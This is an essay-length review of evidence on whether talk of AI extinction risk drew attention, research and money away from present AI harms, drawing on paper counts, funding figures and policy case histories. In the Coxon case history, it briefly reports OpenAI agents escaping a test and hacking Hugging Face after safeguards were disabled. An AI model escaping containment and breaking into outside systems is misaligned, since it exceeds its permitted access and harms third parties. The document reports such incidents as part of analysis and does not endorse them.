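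In 2023, concern about existential risk mostly did not displace policymakers' attention to immediate harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The clearest evidence of displacement was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national policies were better suited to problems such as bias.

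The writer also analysed Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varied), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which the writer admitted was unrealistic.

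Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the spring. Rising totals also don't show that nothing was lost, because ChatGPT had made every AI issue more prominent, and work on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. The analysis is now useful mainly as a record of the first few months.

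Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They classed 31 as about short-term risks, 11 as about long-term risks and 32 as about neither. Articles on both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but those on short-term risks increased more. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risks, and politicians and campaign groups wrote none.

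Two articles suggest how coverage of one subject can prompt coverage of the other. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published another, titled roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". If the second was a reply to the first, a warning about extinction helped get present problems into the newspaper. One of Bruinsma's co-authors also co-wrote the second article, and she left its classification to a colleague. With only 74 pieces, a few prolific writers can change the results.

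In American state politics, long-run AI risks seem to have received too little attention to displace much concern about urgent harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, while none discussed AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, a subject in 48% of the research papers they used for comparison. The committees paid more attention to benefits than to risks of any kind. New Jersey's committee took evidence from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. If discrimination gets too little of these committees' time, enthusiasm for AI is probably a better explanation than fear of extinction.

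Federal documents don't divide neatly between the camps either. MIT's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to sort about 1,000 documents, most of them American, by the risks they address. MIT's list of the least-covered risks includes both environmental harm, a present concern, and the centralisation of power, a largely long-run one. Politicians can also raise both kinds of concern at once. In Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), members of Congress ask for hearings on the dangers of advanced models and the loss of millions of jobs.

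This evidence shows what newspapers and officials paid attention to, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A proper test would count stories or hearings about discrimination in the weeks before and after an unexpected warning about extinction, and compare the change with that in places where the warning got little coverage. A test of funders would need data on applications as well as grants, to show whether work on present harms became harder to finance. The review of anthropomorphism still treated these questions as open in September 2026.

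## Where papers, researchers and money go

If warnings about catastrophe had drawn effort away from immediate harms, some of that shift should show in what researchers publish and what funders pay for. Papers are easier to track than funding, because computer scientists publish much of their work at large annual conferences and anyone can read the titles and summaries.

### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used these records to test whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "disparate impact", and found 11,831 matching papers.

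In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords let through 41% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics keywords let through 56%. A language model therefore screened each title and abstract and removed papers whose main subject was neither field. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

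Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%, while random pairing would have given about half. They call this divide a "schism". When they linked papers that share an author, homophily fell to 71.2%, because one person who writes on both subjects can connect many papers.

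The 83.1% makes the two groups sound more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had mixed records. The figure can't cover only the exclusive authors, because homophily among them would be 100% by definition. Someone whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms, since their joint paper would have to be of both kinds. The calculation must therefore have assigned authors with mixed records to one group, presumably the one whose subject they had written about more.

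The labelling method also raises homophily automatically, because co-authors share a paper and therefore its keywords. For someone with only two papers, that shared paper is half of her record. Roytburg and Miller broke this connection when they shuffled the labels at random for comparison, so part of the gap between 83.1% and chance comes from how they made the labels. They also didn't measure homophily between other specialisms. Computer vision researchers and language researchers probably also write mostly among themselves, without being considered divided.

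Roytburg and Miller's second piece of evidence is that a few people connect the two groups. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect everybody in AI research. They also call the connection fragile, because no chains run through the top 1% once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. The same happened with shuffled labels, as expected if those 100 authors include everyone in the top 1%.

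The distances between people are a better test. This table gives the share of pairs that a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of the cross-group pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the groups are somewhat separated. Yet an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is small enough that it could be due to chance.

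These results fit two specialisms that share many members better than a schism. Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so their network can't show whether the groups are moving apart. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, scientists chose projects badly when they couldn't see what others were working on, but real researchers can find out by reading papers by people they don't know.

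### Papers on harms and papers on everything else

The almost even split between safety and ethics depends on a broad definition of safety, which includes making any AI system more robust or easier to explain. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, limits safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts general reliability in a separate class. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers with their own collection. Only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety met the narrower definition. Under that definition, roughly 1,900 of all the matched papers are on ethics and 700 are on safety.

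Silva and Oduro's own count covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, and a second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| **All papers** | **6,946** | **20,160** |

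Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it is "overshadowing AI ethics". But if safety research displaced other work, it was mostly work on neither topic. The conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so there was more room for every topic.

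At the seven conferences on machine learning and language, the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025, while the share on safety reached 6.4%. This is the best evidence in these counts that safety is displacing ethics, but it is weak. The conferences are growing fast, so the number of ethics papers may still have risen, and nobody knows how many people would have chosen ethics if safety had stayed small.

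Most AI research is about neither safety nor ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly number of papers on those subjects grew by 2,143, while the number on all other subjects grew by 11,071, about five times as much. Some of the other papers are about theory, reliability or uses in science rather than extending what AI can do. Even so, Carlini's estimate that about 80% of papers at a language-model conference were about improving the models is a reasonable guide to where most of the effort goes.

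Most highly cited machine learning papers ignored social harms well before extinction became a popular subject. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. They found that 15% connected the project to a need in society and 1% discussed how it might do harm. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so the percentages don't describe current research.

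### What safety papers are about

Most safety papers at conferences are about technical methods rather than extinction. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers over the six years, and nearly three-quarters were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. That count understates how much work exists on those subjects, because much of it appears in reports from companies and institutes. Still, the growth of safety at conferences is mostly growth in methods, some of which also help with immediate harms. For example, a technique that stops a model from obeying malicious requests can help protect people from fraud.

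Safety and ethics papers seldom involve the people who might benefit. About 94% of safety papers used automatic scores, about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Among ethics papers, 69% used automatic scores, about 10% studied people and 5% audited a system. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

Silva and Oduro, whose main interest is racism, found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because they classified most research on social bias in language models as ethics, so they separately checked the vocabulary of each abstract. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, three described the harm as a safety issue. The others include studies which found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. These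 filters are safety measures, so researchers who build them have good reason to read those studies.

Safety researchers may never come across the 254 papers on race, more than half of which appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the collection. Research on race still grew from 17 papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and it stayed at 5–7% of ethics research throughout. Safety researchers can fairly be criticized for neglecting it, but the counts don't show that they took anything away from it.

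### What AI companies publish

AI companies could use their private records to study how deployed systems affect people, but few of their papers deal with such effects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI released between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left most of the research on bias to the universities.

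Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of deployed systems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects came up in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted nine company papers on medicine and eight on misinformation, compared with 53 university papers on each. None of the papers they found on AI's influence over behaviour dealt with addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

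The search probably missed some relevant work. For influence over behaviour, it used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", so it would have missed a paper about suicidal users that contained none of them. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Counting published papers also misses research that companies keep private. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was keeping results from competitors.

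Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and an ideology of existential risk for the companies' choices. They don't test either explanation, and neither fits the universities' 6% well, because universities have no chatbot to protect and most academics don't work on extinction. Lack of data may explain more of the universities' gap. A company that published research on its users' conversations might give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. The Omidyar Network helped pay for the study and also funds work on AI's social effects, so it has an interest in showing that such work is scarce, though 4% is low enough that the finding would hold even if the figure were well off.

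### What philanthropists pay for

In response to Carlini's keynote, Brown University's CNTR objected that the two kinds of research are unequally funded. This is now clearly true among the largest philanthropic programmes.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large funder with roots in effective altruism. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These totals exclude biosecurity, for which it had committed at least another $150 million so far in 2026. Commitments may be paid out over several years. Epoch AI, for example, will receive $68 million over three years.

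The other side's biggest programme is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the arts, work, democracy, education and security among the programme's subjects. The $500 million covers five years, an average of $100 million a year.

According to Omidyar Network, the coalition planned a small staff for its shared fund and grants from 2026. In May 2026 the fund awarded its first $8 million and set aside $10 million for an open competition, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The recipients include the Pulitzer Center, which got $500,000 to help journalists report on AI, and Data & Society, where Oduro works, according to Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title. Data & Society is leading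 a $3 million project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they want AI to develop.

| Programme | Amount | Per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security, building the field |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $1 billion | The same |
| Humanity AI, from October 2025 | $500 million over five years | $100 million on average | AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security |

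In 2026 the safety programme is about ten times the size of the other programme, up from three and a half times a year earlier. The largest safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is about 120 times what the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023.

The ratio covers only one funder and one coalition. It would change if anyone could count all the money on both sides, including the salaries that universities pay many ethics researchers. The categories are also imprecise. Some of Humanity AI's money will go to artists and schools rather than research on harm. On the safety side, Coefficient Giving is paying Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's chief scientist has also worked on immediate harm, helping to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

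Researchers are much more evenly divided than the money. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 9,634 people had published only on safety, 7,264 only on ethics and 3,792 on both. These counts use the broad definition of safety and include many people with a single paper, but even a large correction would not bring the ratio near ten to one. Safety funding has grown so quickly that Coefficient Giving has trouble spending it well. It says its main constraint is its own staff's time and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. An extra $10 million would probably achieve more among ethics researchers, who are short of money, particularly for studies of people. It would pay for 33 studies like the $300,000 one abandoned by a researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed.

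None of this shows that the safety money would otherwise have gone to work on bias. Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, and it is expanding both this year. A donor who lost interest in AI catastrophe would probably fund malaria nets before audits of hiring software for bias.

### Public money

Government budgets are harder to assign to one side. Britain's £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute pays for work on fraud as well as loss of control, and the Treasury's £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs doesn't clearly belong to either community.

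CNTR complains about cuts in the United States but gives no figures for them. Its argument is plausible, since philanthropists and companies can sustain safety research through a cut in public grants more easily than they can replace a university's social science budget. But someone would have to add up the cancelled grants by subject to know how much of the inequality comes from government.

### Money that depends on AI companies

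Much more private money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

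The very large sums linked to AI companies' foundations and funds are shareholdings, not budgets. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Anthropic plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion.

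Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other causes, perhaps including help with AI's effects on jobs. It has already committed $200 million to that subject, as much as Humanity AI will spend in two average years. If the fund grows as planned, an AI company could become one of the biggest sponsors of work on AI's social effects. The ethics community would then depend on people who profit from the technology, a problem its members see in safety research.

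Funding tied to share prices can also disappear. Austin Chen, who makes grants for AI safety, asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen suspects that several of the field's main donors are heavily invested in AI. A crash could therefore deprive safety researchers of much of their funding just as companies are cutting costs, possibly including their spending on safety.

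### What companies spend on safety and on everything else

Companies disclose little about how they divide their own resources, but in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that they report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

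This is the closest thing to a budget split that any leading company has given, but it covers a single week, and a large training run in that week would have made the safety share smaller. The share of computing power is also a poor guide to the share of staff. A researcher can spend months reading a model's answers or designing a test while using hardly any computing power, so safety could have far more than 6% of the people.

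OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If a job used to take 100 units of computing, it now takes 120, and monitoring accounts for a sixth of the total. This is OpenAI's best-known figure, but it covers monitoring systems at work, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which is for research.

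Neither figure measures how many people work on safety. The nearest evidence is that OpenAI dissolved three teams with safety responsibilities between May 2024 and February 2026, according to the Huxiu commentary *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026). Their members may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company, so the closures are better evidence that safety work lost independence than that it shrank.

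The same commentary says that over 11 months Anthropic signed contracts for computing capacity that could cost up to $517 billion, mostly over the next ten years. The exact sum deserves some caution because the commentary is an opinion article on Huxiu, a Chinese business site. Part of the capacity will also serve customers instead of training new models. Spread evenly over ten years, the $517 billion comes to about $52 billion a year for one company. Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is about 2% of that annual figure, and Humanity AI's planned spending over five years is slightly less than 1% of it.

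## Case histories of public disputes and official agendas

Paper counts and funding totals show where effort went, but not why a minister changed an agency's remit or a foundation made a grant. Case histories can help explain these decisions. They establish the order of events, which rules out some explanations, since a warning in September can't have caused a grant in August. They also record the reasons people gave at the time, although politicians don't always give their real reasons.

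Case histories can't show what would have happened if attention had been divided differently. If a bill on dangerous models follows a warning about extinction, someone may have started drafting it months earlier. If legislators delay a rule against discrimination while public debate centers on superintelligence, they might have delayed it anyway. The cases below run from 2023 to 2026, and in each, defenders of one concern said at the time that it was losing out to the other.

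### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first two of these changes had arguably begun. The signatories also called for watermarks on synthetic media and for companies to be liable for harm.

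Nine days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", warned that language models absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from and produce fluent sentences without understanding them. The letter cited the paper in its first footnote to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. The four did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They also thought the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

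Their complaint was unfair about synthetic media, which was the subject of the letter's first question and one of its proposals, but fair about workers. The letter expressed concern for people who might lose their jobs to AI, but not for the people whom companies already paid very little to label AI training data.

No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The letter's main demand did not visibly shift resources, though it brought the subject a great deal of press coverage.

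On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much less demanding statement. Its single sentence called for the risk of extinction from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, which made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign, along with more than 100 professors of AI. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that bias and misinformation were also urgent and that societies could manage several risks at once.

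Late in June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues, and suggested that such talk helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replied that such high stakes put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set the worry aside, and that he saw no sign *Nature* had assembled the expertise to meet that burden.

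Price's argument about the burden of proof is a good answer to the editors' dismissal of the risk, but it doesn't address their other claim, that news coverage of the subject was taking attention from present harms. On that, Price said only that time and money are finite and that people should work on both kinds of risk together to avoid inefficient specialisation.

The clearest movement of money that year was in Britain, where the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models on 24 April. That was about five weeks before the one-sentence statement, so it is hard to credit the statement with the funding. At first, ministers described the money largely as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI of its own. Over the summer they turned the taskforce towards testing models for danger, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The warnings may well have influenced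 that change. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. But if testing took this money from anything, it was from plans to build British AI, not from work on bias, which had never been promised it.

Rules on present harms continued to take effect in the meantime. On 5 July New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit before they use automated tools to choose between job applicants. The city council had passed the law in 2021, so the letters did not prompt it, and there is no sign that they hindered it. Later that month, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included testing for dangerous abilities and research on bias and privacy.

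### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely believe it "could kill us all" this decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, collected replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally the most worried.

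Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Paul Christiano, who had since served as head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk given recent progress. Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value, though it is easier to accuse colleagues who stayed.

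The post passed 150 million views within days. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) calls it perhaps the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. The possible reasons she gives include a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which gave people an example to picture, and existing anxiety about data centres and jobs. If she is right, worries about present harms helped make the public receptive to a warning about extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

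Forlini complains that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a danger and no proposals, and this seems right. Coxon's post is decent evidence of what people inside two companies believe, but very little evidence that they are correct. Hubinger's 10% figure has the same weakness. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that both men spoke in good faith but is dismayed that few interviewers asked how Hubinger arrived at the figure.

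Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was the most senior official to reject the warning. On 10 September he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work and destroy humanity. He thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with such harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

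Michael had his own reasons to doubt people from Anthropic. He had helped lead negotiations in which the company demanded extra safeguards on military uses of its models. The talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the two sides were in court when he spoke. He dismissed both mass unemployment and extinction in the same sentence, and he wasn't arguing for more attention to present harms either. Dividing the debate into people who fear extinction and people who fear everyday harm leaves him out, although he probably has more influence over how the American military uses AI than anyone in either group.

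### The complaint that present harms lost out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, replied on the same day as Michael. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and welcomed what the post had revealed about the thinking inside the companies. But he argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that ten years of talk about doom had made matters worse. In his account, every new warning brings AI companies more investment, and this concentrates power, which is itself dangerous. He added that the safety research paid for by worried donors had produced no working solution to the main problem.

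Hubinger had just conceded much of that last point. The claim about investors is harder to accept, because the popularity of new products may be a simpler explanation for the investment, as Swoboda and colleagues argued of the boom that followed ChatGPT. Anthropic held a record share sale soon after its own researchers said its technology might kill everyone, so the warning evidently didn't deter buyers, but that doesn't show that it attracted them.

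Philip Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, sexual images of children, copyright and faked political videos. He repeats a suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher, that claims about existential risk may obscure such problems, whether or not anyone intends it. He also objects to headlines in which a model "goes rogue". As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out, OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the Hugging Face test and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and its staff could have stopped the model if they had been watching. Ball therefore blames the incident on the company's carelessness. Someone who fears loss of control could accept this account and remain just as worried, because the danger they describe depends on companies being careless with much stronger models.

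In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real scare between two nuclear powers. His example doesn't fit neatly into the category of immediate harm, since a nuclear war would also be a catastrophe. He was objecting to the attention given to one possible disaster when an existing technology had nearly caused another.

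In an interview on 2 November, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wanted a policy that encourages companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and feared that nobody could discuss it while the panic was about everybody dying.

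Mollick thought AI's benefits were also getting too little attention. Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Mollick said the same technology that is damaging schools might become a universal tutor, and that it could improve health care in ways less grand than curing cancer. He worried that people weren't making the choices they have about how the technology works.

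Mollick was asking for work that would show, for example, which pupils learn from an AI tutor, or what a teacher should do when pupils stop writing their own essays. AI companies advertise benefits all the time, and the American state committees that Migineishvili and colleagues studied paid more attention to benefits than to any risk, but advertising a tutor doesn't answer these questions. This work belongs to neither camp, because researchers on harm study what AI does wrong, and companies would mostly prefer to sell AI before doing it.

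None of these critics measured what they said was happening, and their articles even contain some evidence of the opposite. Mills's first question to Mollick was about researchers who warn of extinction, and Mollick's answer brought up jobs, schools and hospitals, which readers might not otherwise have read about that day. Coxon gave Ball an occasion to draw attention to fraud and faked videos, though Ball names those harms in only one sentence of an article about how people discuss doom. Coverage of this kind may be a poor substitute for a reporter spending a month with the victims of a scam.

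### What Washington did next

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days of the post. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but liked the idea of the committee, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when a panel could do it.

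The House of Representatives had only four working days left before the November elections. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, which are already a concern, and gave no sign of wanting anything broader.

Some of what followed the warning was already under way. Senator Ted Cruz said that week that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026) in late July that he had already spent "quite a while" on it. OpenAI was also pressing for compulsory national safety rules, after trouble with its own agents. But Reuters found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included lawmakers who seldom speak about AI. The post probably brought new people to a subject that others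 had been working on for months.

The early results were limited. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that negotiators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the election.

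On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and CBS News called it "morally binding" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These steps will have discouraged anyone who hoped that official alarm would slow the companies down.

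Hearings followed quickly. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on disaster management that he saw about a 50% chance of AI doing all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Coxon was due to appear before New York's city council on 5 October, at its Speaker's request, as councillors considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). The day before, Trump had put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission's ordinary work includes protecting consumers from fraud, so its chairman now has to divide his time between that work and the task force.

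By early December there was more to show. The Force had given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and three substantial bills were before Congress, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, limit how fast abilities grow |
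| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | License each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in place. SAFE is the only one with a sponsor from each party. Apart from its emergency powers to stop a model, most of SAFE would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

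The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could claim compensation. Although fear of future systems largely inspired the bill, this provision would help victims of present harm. But these bills are about the most advanced models, so they probably wouldn't cover a simple program that rejects job applicants because of their sex.

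There is less evidence that the warning affected funding. Coefficient Giving had committed its $352 million for August before Coxon resigned. Britain promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million in October. The timing is consistent with the warning having influenced that decision, but treasuries usually negotiate such packages over months. Under the American accord, companies pay for their auditors, and researchers receive no direct funding.

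New York closed 12 deepfake pornography sites in the same month as the warning, so officials could evidently attend to present harms as well. Nobody seems to have tested Mollick's claim with a before-and-after count of hearings and news stories. Coxon's post would suit such a count unusually well because few people outside Anthropic could have known it was coming.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

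The declarations that governments sign at the AI summits are a public record of what they focus on. Britain hosted the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Summit | Signatories | Emphasis of the declaration | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Serious or catastrophic harm from the most capable models | A shared scientific report on AI risks |
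| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion, as equal aims | 16 companies promise to set limits beyond which risks are intolerable |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Access, jobs, sustainability and market concentration | A $400 million foundation for AI in the public interest |
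| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and Britain | Spreading AI's benefits and access to it | Companies promise data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

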